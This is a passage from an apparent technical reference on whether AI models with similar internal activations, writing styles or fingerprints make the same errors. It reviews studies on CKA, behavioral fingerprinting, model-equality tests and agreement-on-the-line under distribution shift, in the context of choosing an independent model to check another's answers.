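The choice of layer also affects the results. In the first layer, sentences with scrambled words aligned almost as well as intact ones, and the gap widened only in deeper layers. When both models received lists of made-up words, RSA was still 0.31, so some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning. None of the 16 models has more than about 7 billion parameters, and half are older models, such as BERT, that encode text instead of generating it. The figures may therefore not hold for today's strongest models.

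### Does inner likeness imply shared errors?

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Their definitions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "similar". Let X be the input, Y the right answer, and Z₁ and Z₂ two networks' activations. I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about X once Z₁ is known.

- **Representational similarity:** I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0. Neither set of activations adds anything about the input to the other.
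- **Functional similarity for a task:** I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0. Neither adds anything about the right answer.

The first condition implies the second when the input determines the right answer, because activations that add no information about the input then cannot add any about the answer. The reverse does not hold, because two networks can keep the same information about the answer but discard different details of the input. A practical version allows only certain conversions from one set of activations to the other, such as linear maps. It requires that each network always give the same activations for the same input, and that two permitted conversions applied in a row also form a permitted conversion.

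In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, stitching became more certain to preserve over 95% of the original accuracy as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs of layers with low similarity also preserved that much accuracy. The experiment compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

The proof applies only to exact equivalence, so it doesn't cover representations that merely have a high similarity score. For example, a linear map can predict R's activations from T's with 99% of the variance explained, and T's from R's perfectly, but if the task is to name the input, R can get all four right and T at most three. Functional similarity here also refers to the information available to a network's later layers, whereas elsewhere in this reference it refers to similarity of outputs, and two networks with the same information can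 still give different outputs.

Two networks can have exactly P's activations but different output layers. Suppose the first answers "yes" when the sum of the two activations is positive, as it is for inputs 1 and 3, and the second answers "yes" when the first activation minus the second is positive, as it is for inputs 1 and 4. If the right answer is "yes" only for input 1, the first network is wrong only on input 3 and the second only on input 4. Their CKA is 1 and each is 75% accurate, but they share no errors, so each could be used to catch the other's only mistake.

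Two networks can also behave identically while their internal representations differ. Suppose both decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. One identifies the digit, using a separate neuron for each of the ten, and then looks up its parity. The other has one neuron for odd digits and one for even. If both classify every image correctly, they always give the same answer, but their CKA is only 0.33 when all ten digits are equally common. They could also share every error if they misread the same badly written digits.

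Evidence from language models is thinner. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of 14 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each pair of models, they calculated CKA separately for questions with different outcomes:

| Outcome for the pair | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
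| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |

These results give only limited support for using CKA to predict shared errors. Activations were most alike where both models failed, but they were also more alike where the models gave different answers than where they agreed. The scores are uncorrected and the groups contain different numbers of questions, so chance alone would raise CKA in the smaller groups. In a separate comparison, networks with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained networks.

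Neighbor overlap is much less sensitive to width, and it was also higher on questions that most models failed (0.645) than on questions that most got right (0.584). Usama and Chang's results are therefore some evidence that hard questions produce more similar activations. By CKA, the difference was clear for science and misconceptions, slight for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where hard questions scored 0.76 and easy ones 0.89.

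They also report that CKA falls from 0.875 in layers before a model settles on an answer to 0.274 in later layers, which would explain how similar activations lead to different answers. But another of their analyses gives 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274. They advise choosing models for a panel by differences in outputs rather than activations. This is sensible, but they did not test whether pairs of models with higher CKA share more errors overall.

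*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) comes closer to such a test. It used CAPA to compare eight models' answers in 20 languages and found that functional and representational similarity correlate "to a certain degree". A user could not choose a checker based on such a loose correlation.

### When outputs cannot settle the matter

Activations can suggest where to look for shared errors that a test has not revealed. If two models each have nearly identical activations for two inputs with different right answers, both models may confuse those inputs. An evaluator could search for such pairs, write questions about them and compare the models' answers. This would help most with strong models that have made too few errors for a useful two-by-two table. The evaluator has to examine individual inputs, because a single score for a whole layer can hide these cases, as it does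 for R and T.

Activations can also help explain why two models give the same answers throughout a test. If their representations match closely after correction for chance, the models may have a common origin. Researchers can investigate this further by comparing fingerprints, such as the direction in each model's activations associated with refusing a request. If the representations differ, the models may be computing the same answers in different ways, which gives evaluators a reason to test whether they also agree on other inputs. Neither result measures how often one model would miss the other's errors.

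Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of probes, which read a model's activations, were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' own answers, so reading activations does not in itself make a checker more independent. Comparing internal representations also requires access to the models' weights, which rules out most comparisons of commercial models. A developer could compare its own models this way, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to share access to compare a GPT model with Claude.

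## Similarity of free text and behavioral fingerprints

A user without access to the weights can still compare what two models write. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so the comparison has to use the text itself. It may show that two models write similarly, or that one probably derives from the other, but neither result establishes whether they make the same mistakes.

### Measuring how alike open-ended answers are

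The simplest measures count overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of elements that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If one program uses sorting and recursion and another uses sorting and hashing, they share one technique out of three, so the index is 1/3.

Counting shared words misses paraphrases. Researchers therefore often use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For two lists u and v,

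cosine similarity = Σ u(i) × v(i) / √( Σ u(i)² × Σ v(i)² )

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated texts.

The average similarity between all pairs of answers to a prompt measures how varied the answers are. Another way is to sort the answers by idea and calculate the effective number of ideas from each idea's share, p:

effective number of ideas = exp( −Σ p × ln p )

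Three equally common ideas give a value of 3. If 90% of the answers express one idea and two other ideas get 5% each, the value is about 1.5. Computing either measure for one model's answers and then for the pooled answers of several models shows how much variety the extra models add.

Measuring variety requires a baseline, and *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) used human writing. It compared ten readers' reviews of each of 742 books with models' reviews of the same books. The average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from very negative to very positive from book to book, while one Llama 2 model's reviews were positive for nearly every book. GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems also used a narrower range of algorithms than people's did. The reduced variety in code was partly an advantage, because the models favored correct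 and efficient solutions.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared models on a much wider range of requests. They selected 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description. Each of 25 models answered every prompt 50 times, with settings that allow varied answers.

Each model's answers to the same prompt were highly repetitive, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. Some answers from different models matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

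Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the 0.1 figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

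To find a better baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the baseline rate, so some repetition remains.

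That remaining effect concerns repeated answers from one model. The evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker, since their average similarities range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the similarity of two different ideas. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

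The best-known example in the study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 of the original answers and found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The models converge on this prompt, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

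A more basic limit for someone choosing a checker is that these results don't measure shared errors, since two models that both write a river metaphor haven't made a mistake. On questions that do have right answers, the embeddings of a right and a wrong answer may be very close, because "the capital is Canberra" and "the capital is Sydney" are nearly the same sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even on the open-ended prompts, cosine similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea.

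### A fingerprint from one-word answers

Models that give similar answers can still differ in small, consistent ways. A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern of outputs distinctive enough to identify a model or its family. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints from watermarks, which developers add on purpose.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, builds a fingerprint from the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. The method has four steps:

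1. Ask the model for a single word or number, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favorite color or the result of a coin flip. There are ten such requests in four languages, which makes 40 combinations.
2. Repeat each request 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models.
3. Count how often each answer occurs. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47.
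4. Compare two models' distributions for each combination and average the results.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average,

JSD = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31.

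Bruckner tested 165 models for less than $35. The median divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, 59.5% of the assignments were right, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. One of the families was a group of 17 unrelated models labeled "other", and only one of those was assigned correctly. Among the remaining models, about 66% of the assignments were right.

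The method can also check whether a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. It accepts the claim if the served model's divergence from a trusted copy is below a threshold. When the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates rise to 10.6%.

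The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its divergence from an openly available Qwen model was 0.141, no larger than the divergence between two samples from one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. A customer who used Palmyra X5 to check that Qwen model, believing the two were unrelated, might be getting little more than a second sample from the same model.

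A fingerprint can also miss a real relationship. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to Qwen models' answers than to any Llama model's, apparently because of extensive further training. The method also can't cover models that always reason before answering, which excluded some flagship chat models.

### Telling closely related models apart

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how finely ordinary text can distinguish models. They collected answers to 799 prompts and described each answer in four ways: its layout and length, its grammar and vocabulary, its exact words and letter sequences, and its embedding. They then trained a simple classifier to name the model that wrote an answer, and tested it on prompts it had not seen.

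With one model from each of eight families, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier did far better, even after the researchers removed or rewrote the most obvious clues:

| Version of the text | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 81% |
| Without formatting, punctuation, capitals, or opening and closing words | 67% |
| Paraphrased in full by a language model | 72% |
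| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% |

Closely related models were harder to tell apart, but the order of difficulty was not always as expected. Each of the next comparisons involves two models, so guessing would be right half the time. Developers train a distilled model, or student, to imitate another model, its teacher.

| Pair | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Two Llama models (six pairs) | 61% to 72% |
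| Llama 3.1 8B and its student, Minitron 4B | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student, Gemma 2 2B | 78% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student, Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

Each of the three students was easier to distinguish from its teacher than any two of the Llama models were from each other. Modarres and colleagues conclude that "shared model lineage does not imply similar fingerprints." They did not compare the models' errors, but a student could well learn its teacher's errors without learning its style.

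They also gave two base models extra training in mathematics and varied how strongly they applied it. Each model became easier to distinguish from its original as the strength increased, but versions of the Llama model at neighboring strengths remained almost indistinguishable from each other.

Whether a model family has a recognizable style depends on the measure. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scored models on broad dimensions of style and found that models from the same company usually did not cluster together. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the characters in short continuations of Wikipedia passages and found that families usually did cluster.

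### A fingerprint inside the model

A developer or auditor with access to activations can use a fingerprint based on refusals. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, run harmful and harmless requests through a model and average its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. Xu and Sheng average this direction over the middle layers and compare models by the cosine similarity of their averaged directions.

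The method correctly matched each of the 76 modified models tested to one of six base models. Distillation and pruning (removing part of a network) weakened the signal. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other versions of the same model.

Separately trained models had similarities close to 0. The neurons of one model don't correspond to those of another, so the two directions would probably look unrelated even if the models refused exactly the same requests. The name "behavioral fingerprint" is therefore a little misleading here, since the score detects shared weights.

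### What each test means by "independent"

Fingerprints measure how similar models are. Several groups have instead developed formal tests that check whether the data contradict a given hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues start from the hypothesis that two endpoints (the addresses through which providers serve models) produce the same distribution of text. They collect answers from both and count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token:

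distance = average matches within sample 1 + average matches within sample 2 − 2 × average matches between the samples

If the endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints should match about as often as answers from the same one. The test rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same when the distance between the answers is much larger than chance would produce. With ten answers per prompt, it detected changes such as compression or watermarking 77% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had less success. Its tests of a smaller model usually missed compression, and different providers' software sometimes made the same model look different.

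*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two models began training from independently drawn random weights. The test reorders one model's hidden neurons many times, which leaves its outputs unchanged, and measures how closely its weights match the other model's each time. If the original order matches better than almost all the others, the models probably share an ancestor. Among 210 pairs of models with the same architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs.

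*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of training data to test whether a suspect model derives from a developer's model. Models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. If the suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts from late in the developer's training run than to earlier ones, it probably derives from the developer's model. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's randomly ordered training run.

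These definitions classify the same pairs of models differently:

| Test | Hypothesis that the test tries to reject | A student trained on its teacher's outputs | Two models trained separately on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Both endpoints produce the same distribution of text | Different, if their text differs | Different, if their text differs |
| Zhu and colleagues | The starting weights were independent | Independent | Independent |
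| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect model is unrelated to one training run | Not independent | Independent, if each run shuffled the data separately |
| Error correlation | Joint failures are no more common than the error rates predict | Unknown until measured | Unknown until measured |

A failure to reject also means different things across the tests. In the test by Gao and colleagues, it means the models could still be identical, whereas in the next two it means they could still be unrelated.

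None of the first three tests measures mistakes. Two models trained separately on similar data count as independent, yet Kuditipudi and colleagues found that they can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. *Stemma* (2026), another test of origin, also classifies two models as unrelated if neither derives from the other, even if their training or performance is similar. The audit by Kuai and colleagues measures shared failures but does not establish what caused them.

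### Sounding alike and failing alike

Suppose three models, D, E and F, answer six questions. D and F begin every answer with "Great question!" and write in the same style, while E always begins with "In short".

| | Opening words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | Great question! | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| **E** | In short | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
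| **F** | Great question! | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Models D, E and F are equally accurate. D gets two questions wrong, and E gets the same two wrong, even though anyone can tell their answers apart by the first word. F writes exactly like D but answers both questions correctly, so F is better than E for checking D's answers.

This can happen because fingerprints rely mostly on choices that do not affect whether an answer is right, such as favorite words or numbers. They also work best where a prompt leaves the model free to choose. Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right on 88% of creative tasks and 95% of requests for arguments or advice, but on only 36% of rewriting tasks. Evaluators count errors on questions with a single right answer, which also leave little freedom.

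The topics a model tends to write about are no better a guide to its weaknesses. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models almost empty prompts, such as "Actually,". More than half of what OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models wrote was about programming or mathematics, and less than 0.2% was about law. Yet Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS is not necessarily worse than other models on tests of legal knowledge.

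On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' text accounted for 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies, which gives a rough idea of how closely text is related to performance. Some endpoints wrote very different text but had similarly low accuracy, because there are many ways to write a wrong program. An accuracy gap also does not show which problems both endpoints failed.

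### What a match is good for

A fingerprint is useful when a vendor does not disclose its model's origin. If the fingerprint of a supposedly independent checker matches that of the model it checks, the user has good reason to suspect a common origin and should compare the two models' errors before relying on the checker. The user cannot infer the conditional miss rate from the match, because further training may have changed which questions the checker gets wrong.

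The absence of a match is much weaker evidence than a match. The Nemotron model and the distilled students all had known relatives that their style did not reveal, and even models from different families often fail on the same inputs.

Tests of whether an endpoint still serves the same model can also show when an error table may be out of date. The table describes the two models as they were when the evaluator tested them, and a provider may later compress or replace one of them without notice. An evaluator can repeat the equality test regularly and measure the errors again if the test detects a change in the text. Each test cost under a dollar for the endpoints that Gao and colleagues audited.

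## Whether similarity measured on familiar data holds on unfamiliar data

An error table can also go out of date when the models stay the same and the data change. Evaluators usually compare two models on a published test, and a user may then rely on the pair to review insurance claims or a new codebase. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define a distribution shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs X and right answers Y:

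P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use

"Familiar" data here includes both the data developers trained the models on and the data an evaluator compared them on, because both matter to someone choosing a checker.

In the mildest shifts, only the mix of questions changes, and a user can reweight the joint failures on easy and hard questions, as in the earlier example where half of the questions were hard. That calculation assumes error rates on each kind of question stay the same, which may be false if the new questions are unlike any in the test. Even a change of format can matter. All the models in Chen's panels failed together more often once Chen removed the answer options.

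The evidence on whether similarity carries over to new data differs for raw agreement (here, how often two models give the same answer), excess agreement and joint failure.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Much of the research comes from the related problem of estimating a model's accuracy on unlabeled data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier twice on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the pictures. They counted how often the two runs disagreed on new pictures of the same kind. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) had reported a similar match for runs trained on separate sets of pictures.

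Two classifiers with the same error rate need not disagree at that rate. If each is wrong on 10% of pictures, they might never disagree, if they make exactly the same mistakes, or they might disagree on 20%, if they are never wrong on the same picture. A disagreement rate of 10% therefore implies that they share some errors. With only two possible answers, each is wrong alone on 5% of pictures and both are wrong on another 5%, so each is wrong on half of the pictures the other gets wrong. With more possible answers, that share is at least half, because the classifiers can also disagree by giving different wrong answers to the same picture.

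Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average, two runs disagree as often as a single run is wrong, if the runs are calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog" for each picture in a set. The group is calibrated if 80% of those pictures really show cats and 20% show dogs. A randomly chosen run is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two randomly chosen runs agree with the same probability, 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 0.32.

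The proof also covers unfamiliar data if the runs are still calibrated there. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on each of the others. For networks pretrained on a large photo collection, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

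*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) argues that the method is circular, because checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data requires the right answers, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration deteriorated as the runs disagreed more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

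### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a regularity that doesn't depend on calibration. Miller and colleagues had already plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data. The points often fell close to a straight line after a rescaling:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

This is accuracy-on-the-line. The probit function Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from item response theory. Baek and colleagues discovered that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows a line too, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

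Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

They tested hundreds of networks of many designs on more than 20 datasets. In this selection, each cell gives the figure for accuracy and then the one for agreement:

| New data | Slope | Intercept | Variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second collection of ImageNet-style photographs | 0.95 / 0.97 | −0.31 / −0.27 | 99.7% / 99.3% |
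| Small photographs with artificial snow | 0.76 / 0.77 | −0.29 / −0.27 | 97% / 97% |
| Satellite images | 0.95 / 0.95 | −0.16 / −0.12 | 99.8% / 99.5% |
| Wildlife photographs from camera traps | 0.70 / 0.41 | −0.04 / −0.09 | 74% / 42% |
| Images of cancer tissue | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 26% / 23% |

When the models' accuracies did not fall on a line, as with the wildlife and tissue images, their agreement rates did not either. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can plot agreement on both datasets, check whether the points form a line, and, if they do, apply that line to the models' known accuracies to estimate their accuracy on the new data. A refined version of this procedure missed the true accuracy by about 2 percentage points or less on seven of the eight datasets with a clear line, and by 3.9 points on the other. Estimates that used the disagreement rate as the error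 rate were off by 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same eight datasets.

The matching slopes and intercepts appear specific to neural networks. Random forests and other older classifiers sometimes had agreement lines too, but these differed from their accuracy lines. Baek and colleagues had no explanation for the match.

### Lower similarity with more joint failures

Suppose two models answer questions with two options. On familiar questions, each is right 90% of the time and they agree 92% of the time. Suppose also that a line with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5 relates familiar to unfamiliar questions for both accuracy and agreement, once the values are rescaled with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the rescaled accuracy on unfamiliar questions is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65, and Φ(0.65) gives an accuracy of 74%. The same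 calculation gives an agreement of 78%.

With only two options, every disagreement is an error by exactly one model, so the joint failure rate follows from the other figures:

joint failure rate = (e(A) + e(B) − disagreement rate) / 2

| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 74% |
| Agreement | 92% | 78% |
| Error consistency | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Joint failure rate | 6% | 15% |
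| Conditional miss rate | 60% | 57% |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 6.5% | 19% |

Agreement and error consistency both fall on the new data, so the models look less alike. But they fail together more than twice as often, because each makes many more errors. Each model still catches about two fifths of the other's mistakes, but when the two give the same answer, it is now wrong almost one time in five. Users would be badly misled if they took the lower similarity to mean that checking one model against the other had become safer.

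These numbers are invented but not extreme. If the task had two options, the lines that Baek and colleagues measured for artificial snow would give the same two models 75% accuracy, 79% agreement and 14% joint failure.

These results are better evidence that raw agreement carries over to unfamiliar data than that excess agreement does. The networks varied widely in accuracy, and accurate networks agree more on any data, which is enough to produce much of the pattern. Error consistency depends on much smaller differences. If agreement in the example were 2 points above or below the line, error consistency would be 0.47 or 0.37 instead of 0.42. So even when a line fits almost perfectly, a user may not be able to tell which of two equally accurate pairs has more errors in common.

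### Copies of one pretrained model

The method works only if models agree less on data they find harder. That is doubtful for models that start from the same weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined this for large pretrained models, which developers adapt to a task with a small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning. The study made several fine-tuned copies of one model and varied a single source of randomness at a time:

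- the starting weights of the final layer;
- the order of the training examples;
- which tenth of the training examples each copy received.

Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With a different order or different training examples, the copies agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, so the accuracy estimated from agreement hardly fell. For the image model CLIP on altered photographs, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with a different order and 36% with different examples. The differences between methods were smaller for language models that answered questions about Amazon reviews, but random final layers still had the lowest error (6%, compared with 10% for a different order and 16% for different examples). Different training examples helped surprisingly little, given that people often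 recommend them for making models diverse.

The study also combined language models pretrained on different text, and their accuracy and agreement followed matching lines on question answering and text classification. This result is encouraging because, of these experiments, this one most resembles using a checker from another developer. However, the models included BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and researchers had fine-tuned all of them for the task. A chatbot that reviews another chatbot's work in 2026 usually follows a prompt instead, so these lines may not apply to it.

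The failures with similar copies show that a model can be a poor check on a close relative. Suppose the two models in the example each fell to 74% accuracy but still agreed on 92% of answers. Both would be wrong on 22% of questions, and each would miss 84% of the other's errors. A user without labels would see the same agreement as before and might conclude that nothing had changed.

### Shared shortcuts

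Models with different designs can also keep agreeing as their accuracy falls. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied spurious correlations, cues that accompany the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. In one dataset, for example, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. They trained 500 classifiers on each dataset, typically with 90% of the pictures fitting the pattern, and tested them on an even mix of pictures that fit it and pictures that didn't.

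On the three datasets with a spurious correlation, agreement on the new mix was consistently higher than accuracy would predict, so the method of Baek and colleagues would have overestimated accuracy. On three datasets without such a correlation, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly. Liang and colleagues suggest that models of all abilities learn the same shortcuts to varying degrees, which makes their errors coincide.

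Two models can remain equally similar on unfamiliar data while failing together more often. In an extreme case, two classifiers look only at the background, labeling every indoor picture a cat and every outdoor picture a dog. If 90% of familiar pictures fit that pattern but only half of the new ones do, the share of pictures both classifiers get wrong rises from 10% to 50%. Their agreement stays at 100% and their error consistency at 1, because they always give the same answer.

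Errors in the training labels can cause a different failure. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained classifiers on handwritten digits whose color was a misleading clue to the right answer. When some labels were wrong and the classifiers fit the training data exactly, including the errors, accuracy on unfamiliar data no longer followed its usual linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data. The relationship held when training stopped before the classifiers memorized the wrong labels.

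Other researchers use disagreement to calculate an upper limit on a model's error instead of an exact estimate. They train a second model to agree with the first on familiar data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the two models still disagree little on the new data, the first model's error there should be limited. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tested two earlier limits of this kind and a new one. On a re-collected set of small photographs, the true error was 9.3% and all three limits were above it. After deliberate alterations at an attack rate of 50%, the true error was 35.7% and all three limits were too low, the earlier two at 15.4% and 20.2% and the new one at 28.5%. The new limit did hold on similarly attacked photographs with artificial frost.

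### A hundred near-identical test scores

Shortcuts can keep models similar in cases where that similarity is worrying, but models that look almost identical on a test can also diverge on new data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, the sentence-implication task that Kohli also used. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

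On new MNLI items, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label on 93.1% of items on average. Of the 9,815 items, every run was right on 6,526 and every run was wrong on 526. These figures imply that a typical run was also wrong on at least 78% of the items another run got wrong, so an evaluator would reasonably have treated the runs as near copies.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on this shortcut will accept that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The best run would therefore catch 66% of the worst run's errors, compared with at most about 22% of a typical run's errors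 on MNLI. It would still be a weak checker, since guessing would be right half the time.

Performance was reasonably consistent across runs on five of the six main HANS categories. The runs differed greatly on the sixth, where the words overlap but the implication does not hold, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Training data and test scores do not determine which of many possible models a training run will produce, a problem researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) treats it as a general obstacle to trusting machine learning systems. Because of underspecification, a similarity score can depend more on the test than on the models. If a shortcut fails on only a few test items, a model that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't will look alike on that test.

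Models that score alike on a familiar test may still differ in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 runs. The runs that relied on the shortcut and those that generalized better occupied separate basins, which are regions of possible weights where training error is low. Grouping the runs by basin divided them in essentially the same way as grouping them by their scores on the difficult HANS items. An auditor with access to the weights could use such groups to choose runs for further testing, though this evidence comes from copies of one small model.

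### Error consistency on altered images

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence about excess agreement, because researchers have measured the same pairs on several kinds of altered pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, introduced the Model-VS-Human benchmark. They also compared ResNet-50 with four other networks:

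| Error consistency of ResNet-50 with | Sketches | Painting styles | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a different standard design | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, a deliberately limited design | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on painting-style images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

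A pair's score varies greatly with the test images. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design but different training images, and their error consistency ranges from 0.09 to 0.67. Testing them only on silhouettes would suggest that they are almost as similar as ResNet-50 and the transformer, while testing them only on edges would show almost no relation between their errors.

The order of the pairs is more stable than the scores. On all five kinds of image, VGG-16 is the closest match to ResNet-50 and the transformer is second, while the order of the other two models varies. Unequal accuracies cap the similarity score, which may explain some of the variation in scores if the accuracy gaps differ between kinds of image. All five kinds of image are unfamiliar, so the table shows how similarity varies between shifts but not how it changes from ordinary photographs to unfamiliar images.

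Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. The two closest pairs in the table fit this explanation, but these experiments tested only image classifiers.

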